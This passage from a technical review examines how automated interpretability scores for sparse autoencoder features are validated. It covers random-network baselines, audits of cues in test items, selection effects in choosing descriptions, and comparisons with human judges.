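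The 2023 paper also gives evidence that would be hard to get from a random model. An SAE is trained on activations, which partly reflect the text, but not on how the rest of the model uses them. If a latent for DNA sequences makes further DNA more likely in the output, that regularity has to come from the model. The researchers had Claude predict which tokens each latent or neuron would promote, based on its description. Claude was right 74% of the time for SAE latents and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. The paper doesn't report this test for the shuffled model, but it would be a natural addition.

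The difference between trained and random models is clearer in board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. They introduced the coverage and reconstruction tests that the MoE-X study later used on chess. As Heap and colleagues summarize the results, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts are sparse in the text itself, which need not be true of a chess concept such as a knight fork. The game transcripts also list moves without showing the board, so a network has to work out where the pieces are. A latent for one recurring move would get a good automated score but would score poorly on a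 test that uses a fixed list of board facts.

Even these tests need a baseline, because much of a board can be predicted without following the game. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports 0.85 as the best board reconstruction score for chess dictionaries. It also reports that counting pieces still on their starting squares gives a score of 0.52 at layer 1, where simple classifiers find little information about the board.

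Within the Pythia family, random models scored lower than trained models at 70 million parameters, and the gap narrowed at larger sizes. This may be due to dictionary size rather than model size. The number of latents was always 64 times the length of the activation vector, so it grew from about 33,000 to about 262,000. A larger dictionary has room for more single-token latents, which random networks are good at producing. An experiment with the same number of latents at every model size would separate the two explanations.

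SAEBench's trained and random copies of Pythia-1B fit this picture, since they differed clearly on sparse probing but only slightly on the automated score.

### Was the score ever a test of learning?

One response to Heap and colleagues is that the score worked as intended. A latent that responds only to "record" is easy to describe, whether or not training produced it, so it should score well. On this view, the random control tests whether the score detects learned features, which it was never meant to do.

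Participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, argued along similar lines. They were discussing whether the finding resembled a brain-imaging study that had detected apparent activity in a dead salmon. One participant attributed the similar scores to single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to explain automatically. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that SAE features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they say explicitly that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. They also say that a random network does perform a simple computation that an SAE might describe faithfully.

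The reply is right that the score measures only how easy features are to describe, so a higher average supports only the claim that one model's features are easier to describe. Researchers comparing architectures usually want to conclude that the new design has learned to compute in a more understandable way, and that claim does need a control for what was there before training.

### Random parts inside the SAE

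Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the SAE to test whether standard scores show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

The first test used artificial activations in which 3,200 known features shared 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. Four kinds of SAE were given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none; for BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of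 them the most common ones. SAEs that reconstruct activations similarly well can therefore differ greatly in how many true features they recover.

The experiments on real activations used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The frozen decoder keeps each latent's output direction at its random starting value. The soft-frozen decoder lets the direction move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder keeps the weights applied to the input at their random starting values, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

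| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated detection, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The comparison used a single run with 200 latents from each SAE, so the gap is about as large as sampling error.

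Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on sparse probing but does much worse on RAVEL. The soft-frozen version matches the trained SAE on RAVEL but trails it on probing. Across all the models, layers and baselines they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

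The baselines also differ in how random they are. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a baseline with this limit can still learn a lot. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers 0.6 to about 0.3, reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. Sparse probing barely changed.

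Detection tests only when a latent is active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. In the baseline that freezes the encoder instead, the activity itself is random, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore shows that a good detection score is poor evidence about a latent's output direction, but not that any random pattern of activity will score well.

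### A null model for each architecture

Changing a model's architecture can change how its features behave even before training. In an ordinary MLP with random weights and ReLU, a neuron is active on roughly half of all tokens. The sparse MLPs in *Sparse Transformer* keep only 8 of 8,192 neurons active on each token, so with random weights a typical neuron would be active on about one token in a thousand. Those tokens would often be the same few words, since a word has a similar input vector each time it appears. A description such as "the word *tasks*" might therefore be accurate before training. MoE-X also makes neurons active less often by design, and a random router in a mixture-of-experts model would probably send a given word to the same experts most of the time.

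A random version of the dense model doesn't control for this. Each architecture needs its own, and the quantity to compare is what training adds to the score:

$$\Delta = \left(S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{sparse}} - S^{\text{random}}_{\text{sparse}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{dense}} - S^{\text{random}}_{\text{dense}}\right).$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Invented detection scores | Random weights | Trained | Gain from training |
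|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Sparse model | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

After training, the sparse model leads by 0.20, but it already led by 0.17 with random weights, so $\Delta$ is only 0.03. If the trained scores were the same but the random sparse model had scored 0.57, $\Delta$ would be 0.18 and nearly the whole lead would have come with training.

*Sparse Transformer* reports a lead of 0.20 over the equally wide dense model, but it scored only trained models, so its results don't show whether random models would have the same lead. Adding random models would be easy, because they need no training and researchers can generate as many as they like.

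This comparison needs more features than a simple comparison of two trained models. With 100 features in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on $\Delta$ is 0.059, compared with 0.042 for the simple comparison. Distinguishing a $\Delta$ of 0.03 from zero would take nearly 400 features per cell.

Subtracting the random model's score favors models with low random scores, since a model whose random control scores 0.72 has less room to improve than one whose control scores 0.55. Training can also replace single-token features with more abstract ones that are harder to describe, so the gain may be zero or negative even when the model has learned a great deal. To help with this, researchers could use token entropy to split the features of all four models into those that respond to one token and those that respond to many, and compute $\Delta$ for each group.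 They should also try more than one kind of random weights, because step 0 and matched weights behaved so differently in Pythia.

The uncorrected lead of 0.20 is still relevant to someone who only wants neurons that are easy to label, whatever its cause. The correction matters for the claim that the architecture led the model to learn more interpretable features.

If two dictionaries share one language model, the equivalent control is to also train both on a copy of that model with random weights. For instance, transcoders might also outscore SAEs on a random MLP if the token's identity is easier to recover from the MLP's input than from its output. The frozen versions used by Korznikov and colleagues are a second control. They did not apply it to transcoders but note that the same procedure would work.

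## Audits of the test items

Chen's October 2026 audit examined the test items, rather than changing the network as random controls do. Chen checked what score a rule could get on the items without reading the description. Such an explanation-free rule uses only how an item was built, meaning the positions of tokens, the marks on them, and the passage each token belongs to, and ignores the words themselves. If the rule scores 0.95 on a set of items, a language model's 0.85 on the same items does not by itself show that the descriptions are good. Three of the four public pipelines Chen audited had cues that such a rule could use.

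### Where the peak falls

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing runs for an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. A run typically has 20 passages where the feature is active and five where it is not. The pipeline cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's peak activation, so the peak usually falls on the ninth token. Chen drew 500 features at random and found the peak there in 91.3% of active passages.

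A rule that accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 1,001 stored runs. The language-model scorers averaged 0.838 on the same items, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The size of the centre rule's lead depends on how Chen reconstructed the marks. Neuronpedia keeps the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The stored activations determine the marks in active passages. In inactive passages, the marks' positions depend on a random seed and on which version of the code ran, which Chen had to infer. If the marks in inactive passages had fallen on random tokens, the centre rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

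The same cropping affects simulation. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations, with no marks involved. Chen derives the score of this prediction exactly:

$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation on centre tokens, $\mu_o$ the average on all other tokens, $\pi$ the share of tokens that are at a centre, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of all activations. For a feature that is active only on centre tokens, the formula becomes

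$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. In 17-token windows $\pi$ is 1/17. If the centre activation varies by half its mean, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the score is $\sqrt{0.941/1.191}$, or 0.89. Twenty passages with equally strong peaks and five with no activity produce exactly that much variation. So a perfectly regular single-token feature, tested on Neuronpedia's usual mixture, gives 0.89 to a rule that knows nothing about it.

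### How the marks differ

Neuronpedia's code also puts different numbers of marks in the two kinds of passage. In an active passage, it marks only tokens with at least 0.3 of the maximum activation. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the feature's average number of active tokens, including weakly active ones, rounded up. Inactive passages in the GPT-2 runs therefore have 3.6 marks on average, while active ones have 1.9. A rule that rejects any passage with the usual number of marks for an inactive passage scores 0.969. This score also comes from rebuilt marks, but it does not depend on the seed because the rule ignores the marks' positions.

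Neuronpedia's newer runs, on Gemma 2 2B, use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere. This removes the position cue, and the centre rule's score falls to 0.552. But the number of marks still differs, at 19.9 against 9.2, and the count rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. There are only 27 of these runs, on 12 features.

EleutherAI's current pipeline, delphi, has another version of the problem. It no longer centres its 32-token windows by default, but its sampler always marks the 25th token of an inactive passage. Only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there. Rejecting every passage with that token marked gives 0.978 on items that Chen built with delphi's code. When Chen turned centring on, that rule stopped working, but a different slot gave away the answer with 0.994 accuracy. (Chen picked the second slot after seeing the data.)

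A general bound covers all of these cases. For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy}(g) \le \tfrac12\,(1 + \text{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the marks of active passages and those of inactive ones. This is the largest difference in probability, between the two kinds of passage, that any pattern or group of patterns can have. It is 0 if both kinds get their marks in the same way and 1 if their patterns never coincide. For the 25th token in delphi, the probabilities of a mark are 1 and 0.043, so the distance is 0.957 and the bound is 0.978, which the rule reaches. If the distance is 0, no rule based on marks can beat guessing.

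Detection items have no marks, so none of these rules can be applied to them. SAEBench, for instance, centres its windows but doesn't mark them. Detection items can still contain other construction errors. Delphi draws its explanation and test passages with the same seed, and Chen found that 10 of each feature's 50 test passages had already been given to the explainer.

### Which passages come first

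The third cue is in OpenAI's simulation data, which mix each neuron's strongest passages with random ones. The released files list the five strongest first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token of the first five passages and 0 for every token of the others. This scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used that order.

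The comparison is still informative, because the rule says nothing about individual tokens. A simulation score pools all tokens of all passages, and so it rewards two skills at once: finding the right passages and finding the right tokens within them. Chen separates the two:

$$r = W + B, \qquad W = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}, \qquad B = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b .$$

The term $W$ comes from variation within passages and contains $r_w$, the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each one's passage average. The term $B$ comes from differences between passages and contains $r_b$, the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages, weighted by passage length. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

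The earlier clarinet sentence, with activations (0, 0, 8, 2, 0), can be paired with five words about tax law that have no activity. About 17% of the variance is between the two passages, so $\eta$ is 0.42. The prediction based on the description "names of woodwind instruments" was (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) for the clarinet sentence and zeros for the tax passage, and it scored 0.97. Of this, 0.83 comes from variation within the passages and 0.14 from the difference between them. A prediction of equal activity on all five words of the clarinet sentence, including "She" and "yesterday", and zeros for the tax passage would score 0.42.

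A prediction that is constant within each passage can score at most $\eta$. On the 400 neurons, $\eta$ averages 0.288, so someone who knew every passage's average activation but nothing about its tokens would score well above GPT-4.

Splitting scores into within-passage and between-passage parts can also change what a gap between two scores means. Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and does not generate text, on the same neurons and descriptions. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Only 0.010 of that lead came from within passages, and by rank correlation Jev scored slightly lower than GPT-4 (0.074 against 0.083). A pooled gap between two architectures could also come mostly from differences between passages, and few papers report enough to tell.

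The table gathers the main results with the basis for each.

| Items | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, fuzzing | mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 | rebuilt marks, inferred seed |
| GPT-2 Small, fuzzing | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 | rebuilt marks, seed irrelevant |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 | rebuilt marks, 27 runs |
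| delphi, fuzzing | mark on the 25th token | 0.978 | not scored | items built by Chen |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | order of passages | 0.227 | 0.160 | rule chosen post hoc |

### Do the scorers use the cues?

A cue in the data does no harm if the scorers ignore it. Chen examined the fuzzing items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. Eleven were active passages with the centre unmarked, and the models correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were inactive passages with the centre marked, and all three models correctly rejected every one. Sixteen items are too few to be conclusive, but a scorer that followed only the centre cue would have failed on all of them. The evidence on the number of marks is less reassuring, because the language models tended, to a modest degree, to do well on the same features as the count rule.

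In the main test, Chen checked whether the position cue changes how features rank. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's crops with their scores on ordinary web text, where the peak could fall anywhere. Before the analysis, Chen decided to call the cue harmful if the scores on the crops correlated more strongly with the centre rule than with the scores on ordinary text. The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the scores on ordinary text, so the test showed no reordering.

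The average score did fall, from 0.478 on the crops to 0.331 on ordinary text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The cue may not explain the drop, since the ordinary text also had longer windows and a larger share of random ones. The test for reordering was also fairly insensitive. On synthetic rankings that mixed the cue with the scores from ordinary text, it detected harm only once the cue had 60% of the weight, and Chen acknowledges that it would have missed a smaller distortion.

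Shuffling the descriptions gives better evidence that scorers read them. The researcher gives the scorer another feature's description and tests it on the same items. The score should drop to about chance if the scorer relies on the description, but only slightly if it works from cues. On the ordinary text, Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions, of which 0.285 came from within passages, and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Position rules were almost no help on this text, where the best single position for all features scored 0.015.

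Chen also computed the score of a rule that uses the true activations to choose the best position for each feature separately. This rule averages 0.171. Llama's result is weaker than it looks because Llama beat the rule on only 25 of 49 features, while Jev beat it on 38. The shuffling control can also reveal a bad scorer. Two open models of the same type as Jev scored 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons, no better than with shuffled descriptions.

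Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small network on the crops of 360 features to predict which tokens would be active, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same network trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The version trained with descriptions scored only 0.193 on ordinary text. The language models in the stored runs had no such training, which may be why they rarely relied on the centre cue.

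### Could architectures differ through the cues alone?

The rest of this paragraph is an inference from the formulas, because Chen did not compare architectures. The centre rule's score depends on how sharply a feature fires. If one architecture produces sharper features than another, its test items are easier for a scorer that uses position, even if the two architectures' feature descriptions are equally good.

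Suppose two features are each tested on 25 windows of 17 tokens, and each is active in 20 of them. In those 20 windows, the sharp feature has an activation of 10 on the centre token only. The broader feature also has an activation of 5 on each of the two tokens on each side of the centre. The centre rule scores 0.89 on the sharp feature and 0.60 on the broader one. It would score 0 on a feature that was equally active on all 17 tokens of its active windows.

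The number of marks responds differently. Both features above get equal numbers of marks in active and inactive passages, because all their active tokens pass the threshold of 0.3. If the broader feature's neighbouring activations were 2 instead of 5, its active passages would have one mark and its inactive ones five, and counting marks would give a perfect score. Weak activations around a peak therefore strengthen the count cue. If a design sets them to zero, as TopK does with all but the largest activations, the loss on this cue could offset the gain on the other, so the net effect has to be measured.

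Designs can differ in sharpness. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) added a training term that rewards a fifth of the latents for staying similarly active from one token to the next. These latents tend to follow the topic of a passage, whereas those of the comparison Matryoshka SAE changed almost token by token. A latent for "discussion of plant biology" should be active across a whole window, so the centre rule would not help a scorer identify where it is active. The temporal design would therefore be at a disadvantage on centred crops with any scorer that benefits from position.

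Differences between existing SAE collections are harder to attribute. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of features responding to one word and its variants was 46 times higher in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B than in a public collection for Llama 3.1 8B. They note that the language models, tokenizers and training data also differ. Converting the Llama SAEs to another activation function had also altered their activations, and a second method, based on decoder directions, did find such features in the Llama SAEs.

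A difference in cues changes the scores only if the cues help the scorer. One result from Chen suggests that they might. Over 50 features, the fuzzing accuracy of two Gemini models correlated at 0.42 and 0.50 with the centre rule's score in simulation. Chen notes that the models may use a cue, or that sharply firing features may be easier to judge. The second would be a legitimate reason for a higher score, since a feature that responds to one word is often easier to describe, but a comparison of architectures would not distinguish it from the use of a cue.

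Researchers could check with little compute whether position explains one architecture's lead over another. They would run the explanation-free rules on both architectures' items, which requires no calls to a language model, and rescore both with shuffled descriptions. Suppose architecture A leads by 0.05. If the lead remains on windows cut at random, and shuffled descriptions score at chance for both architectures, position does not explain it. In a dictionary with many near-duplicates, however, another latent's description will sometimes fit, which raises the shuffled score for a reason unrelated to cues. Drawing the substitute descriptions from clearly different features would avoid this.

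### Choosing by the score

Scores can also rise because researchers select on them. In 2023, for example, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported raising their scores by having GPT-4 propose counterexamples to its description of a neuron, then revise the description based on the neuron's activations on those counterexamples.

A year later, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce made selection the core of their method. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* covers all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. For each description, an explainer wrote 25 candidates, and the pipeline kept the one with the highest simulation score. In one example with five candidates, the scores were 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The same neuron therefore scores 0.25 on average across the candidates and 0.86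 with the best one, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". By January 2026, Liu and colleagues treated this kind of sampling as established practice.

Keeping the best candidate is a sensible way to get good descriptions, but it complicates comparisons because some of the winner's lead is luck. If 25 descriptions were equally good and chance moved each measured score independently by about 0.05, the highest-scoring one would appear roughly 0.10 better than it was. Choi and colleagues tested the winners for 100 neurons on new passages and found that they scored only 0.04 lower on average. This drop is small compared with the gain from selection, but about as large as many reported gaps between architectures.

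Unequal effort in finding descriptions matters more. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 on new passages and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert had tried about three descriptions per neuron and the pipeline 25, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference. The best candidate's average score rose with the number sampled, following a power law. If a paper sampled 25 descriptions for its own architecture and took a single published description for the baseline, the difference in scores would reflect the number of samples as well as the architecture.

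Selecting descriptions by score also favours whatever the score rewards. Transluce's simulator was trained on selected descriptions, and Choi and colleagues warn that it may have learned patterns that people would not find interpretable. Simulation leans towards recall, as EleutherAI observed, so choosing by simulation score probably favours broad descriptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) makes a similar argument about detection. A description such as "plural nouns" can score 0.95 for one feature and almost as well for every similar feature, so optimising an explainer for this score does not encourage descriptions that distinguish one feature from another. McCann did not test this on automated descriptions, but in 722 descriptions written by people, "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and 82% of features shared a description with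 at least one other.

The selection can even be built into the explainer. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to prefer descriptions that lead another model to write strongly activating text. For the same SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, its descriptions produced activating text 46% of the time, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions and 21% for Neuronpedia's default ones. The training reward counts only the strongest activation among the texts written for a description, so a description can score well by naming one very effective trigger. One resulting description lists particular files and classes of the Dart programming language, and the text based on it drove the latent to 136, above its recorded maximum of 81. That description clearly identifies something the latent responds to, but the reward does not measure whether it covers the rest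 of the latent's activity.

#### Filtering features

Filtering features can change a model's average score without changing any description. He and colleagues kept only features that some candidate could activate strongly enough and on which the candidates differed enough. This was harmless because they used the filter to build training data and tested on other features. In an evaluation, the same filter would remove the features that nobody had managed to describe. Suppose that half of a model's features score 0.90 and half score 0.60, for an average of 0.75. If a filter removes two-fifths of the lower-scoring half, the average rises to 0.79. Two architectures with identical features would then differ by 0.04 if the filter affected only one of them. A rule such as "at least ten active passages" can easily cause this when one architecture's features are active less often.

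#### Picking the measure

A researcher who calculates several scores can also report only the best one. If two architectures do not really differ, the chance that at least one of four independent scores shows a significant advantage for the new design, at the usual 5% level, is about 10%. Trying each score with three independent choices of text or explainer raises the chance to 26%. Real scores are correlated, so the true figures would be lower, but the repeated measurements showed that different scores can favour different SAEs even in large samples.

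Scores with the same name may also come from different tests. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes its version of fuzzing as masking tokens, rather than marking them, and asking whether the original token would activate the feature. If the scorer really could not see those tokens, the task was much harder, which might explain why the study's fuzzing scores were close to chance.

### Building better items

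To remove the position cue, Chen cuts windows from ordinary text with the peak at a random place. Chen first joined several stored crops into longer passages, but this only moved the peaks to the centres of the pieces, and a rule based on those centres scored 0.496, slightly above Jev's 0.476. An early attempt at random windows also failed because the peaks collected near the two ends.

The activations also have to be computed correctly. GPT-2 processes the first position of a text in an unusual way, and the SAE's training data began with a special start marker that absorbs this effect. When Chen left the marker out, the median correlation between the activations on the stored crops and Neuronpedia's values was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was included. An architecture comparison that handled the marker correctly for only one of the two SAEs would be invalid.

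For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage of the same length for the same feature. Active and inactive passages then have the same distribution of marks, so every rule based on marks alone should score 0.5 on average. Chen proved this but did not build such items. Natural windows don't remove the differences between passages, so Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of a simulation score alongside the total. Every score should also be reported with the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, on the same items, and the score with shuffled descriptions.

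None of this makes the inactive passages harder, and broad descriptions will still pass when those passages are random. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 of the near-neighbour passages described earlier. It also draws its explanation and test passages from separate sets of articles, and has two language models take turns as explainer and scorer so that neither judges its own descriptions.

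McCann's proposed discrimination score tests whether a feature's description distinguishes it from similar features. For a feature $f$ and a similar feature $g$, the scorer gets $f$'s description and two passages, one that activates only $f$ and one that activates only $g$. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates $f$'s passage higher, averaged over several similar features. A description that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5, however well it does on random text. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann also suggests an alternative that needs no extra scoring, which divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its description. That would be a poor way to compare architectures, because a larger dictionary will repeat more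 descriptions even if its features are just as distinct.

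## Checks against human judgement, known answers and interventions

A shuffled-description control can show that a scorer uses the description, but not that a person would find the feature clear, that the highest-scoring description is the right one, or that the feature does what the description suggests. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on one language model at a time.

### People as judges

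According to the contribution notes in OpenAI's 2023 study (Bills et al.), human contractors wrote explanations of neurons as a baseline for GPT-4 and also evaluated explanations. If the human-written explanations of a neuron also score badly, a weak explainer is probably not the whole problem. If people and the simulator disagree about the same explanation, the simulator may be at fault. Both tasks involve a written explanation, so neither can show directly whether the neuron itself is interpretable.

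Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, scored latents without generating explanations of them. They call a latent interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, whether or not that person could put the pattern into words. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. The pipeline marks the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder. The judge then has to pick the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

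The two authors were the human judges. They judged 105 latents from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, using 10 to 20 sets of passages for most latents. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the active passages came from the strongest tenth of a latent's activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. On 40 latents that both judged, their scores correlated at 0.87, though each of these latents had only three to five sets.

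The table shows how strongly each automated score correlates with human accuracy on the 105 latents.

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder task, language-model judge | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Detection, the score behind most of the architecture comparisons above, correlates least with the human scores. With 105 latents, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.32 to 0.61 for detection and 0.68 to 0.84 for fuzzing, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Some of the difference may come from the task, because the intruder task and fuzzing both show marked tokens, while detection, which the human judges didn't do, shows none. The human scores are also noisy. With 15 sets per latent, a latent's accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which lowers every correlation in the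 table.

Agreement with human judgement also depends on which model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the intruder task correlated with human accuracy at 0.83, compared with 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. People were mostly more accurate than the language models. Paulo and Belrose see this as encouraging because it suggests that the models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see.

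Example embedding needs no large language model. It works like the embedding score described earlier, but compares each new passage with active and inactive passages instead of with a description. In the 2025 version of the paper by Paulo and Belrose, which covered 56 latents, this score's correlation with human accuracy was only 0.48. They suspected that the embedding model wasn't processing the marks properly, so they trained another on marked examples, and the correlation rose to 0.78. The training examples came from latents that had already scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which may partly explain why the new version agrees so well with fuzzing (0.87).

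### Poor descriptions and unclear features

Using the intruder task and detection together can show where a low score comes from. If judges find the intruder for a latent 95% of the time but its description scores only 0.60 on detection, the examples have a recognisable pattern that the description doesn't capture. If both scores are low, the judges can't see a pattern in the input, although the latent may still have a clear effect on the output, like the earlier latent that promotes words about reputation.

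The same reasoning applies to comparisons between architectures. If model A's features beat model B's on detection but not on the intruder task, A probably leads on detection because its features are easier to describe in words.

However, the intruder task is a poor test of whether a feature has one meaning. Suppose a latent responds equally often to woodwinds and tax forms, and the judge recognises both themes perfectly. The four active passages all share one theme an eighth of the time and split evenly three-eighths of the time. In both cases the intruder is obvious because it is the only passage that matches no other. The other half of the time they split three and one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the unmatched active passage. The expected accuracy is therefore 75%, which counts as fairly high interpretability on the paper's scale. With three equally common meanings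 it would still be 56%.

The task also needs the controls from earlier sections. A single-token latent in a random network would probably score very well, since four passages would have "tasks" marked and the fifth would have some other word marked. The placement of the marks could also reveal the answer. Paulo and Belrose match the number of marks in the intruder to the average in the active passages, but place the intruder's marks at random. If a latent is active on runs of adjacent tokens, the intruder may be the only passage with scattered marks.

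A variant of the task tests whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. All five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range than the other four. If latents were either on or off and had one meaning, judges would do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest 51% of the time. It picked out a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, perhaps because it treated the strong passage as the most typical example and chose the odd one from the rest. The 51% result rules out that most of these latents are both on-or-off and monosemantic, so a description based only on the strongest passages will often leave something out.

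Paulo and Belrose's results do not show whether dropping the explanation changes how SAEs rank. They also ran their methods on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and on skip transcoders for Pythia-160M, and they report how the scores correlate across latents within each dictionary, but no average score for any dictionary. The correlation between the intruder task and detection was 0.67 on Gemma and 0.55 on Pythia, so the two methods could rank dictionaries differently. The intruder task needs only text and activations, so researchers could run it on two language models as easily as detection. Running it on the sparse and dense models of *Sparse Transformer* would show whether the sparse model's lead of 0.20 depends on written descriptions.

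### Where a description goes wrong

FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, keeps the description. Besides purity and faithfulness, which came up earlier, it has two scores, clarity and responsiveness, that share a formula:

$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|.$$

Here $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a random passage that contains the described concept, and $a_n$ is its activation on a random passage that doesn't. If $a_c$ is higher than $a_n$ in 90% of pairs, the score is 0.8. The clarity score uses concept passages that a language model writes from the description. The responsiveness score uses the same rated passages as the purity score.

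Different faults lower different scores. One feature responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the description is close to the real concept, but clarity is low because newly written sentences about belts don't activate the feature. Another feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity. When a description captures a feature's main concept and purity is still low, the feature is probably polysemantic.

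Puri and colleagues compared MLP neurons with SAE latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using about 1,000 random features for each average.

| Features and descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, study's own descriptions | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents, study's own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents, study's own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
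| SAE with 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia's | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Neurons lead on clarity, while the smaller SAE leads on responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are closer to having one meaning but harder to describe precisely. However, the results depend heavily on the descriptions. With Neuronpedia's descriptions (last row), the same SAE loses its advantage on both responsiveness and purity.

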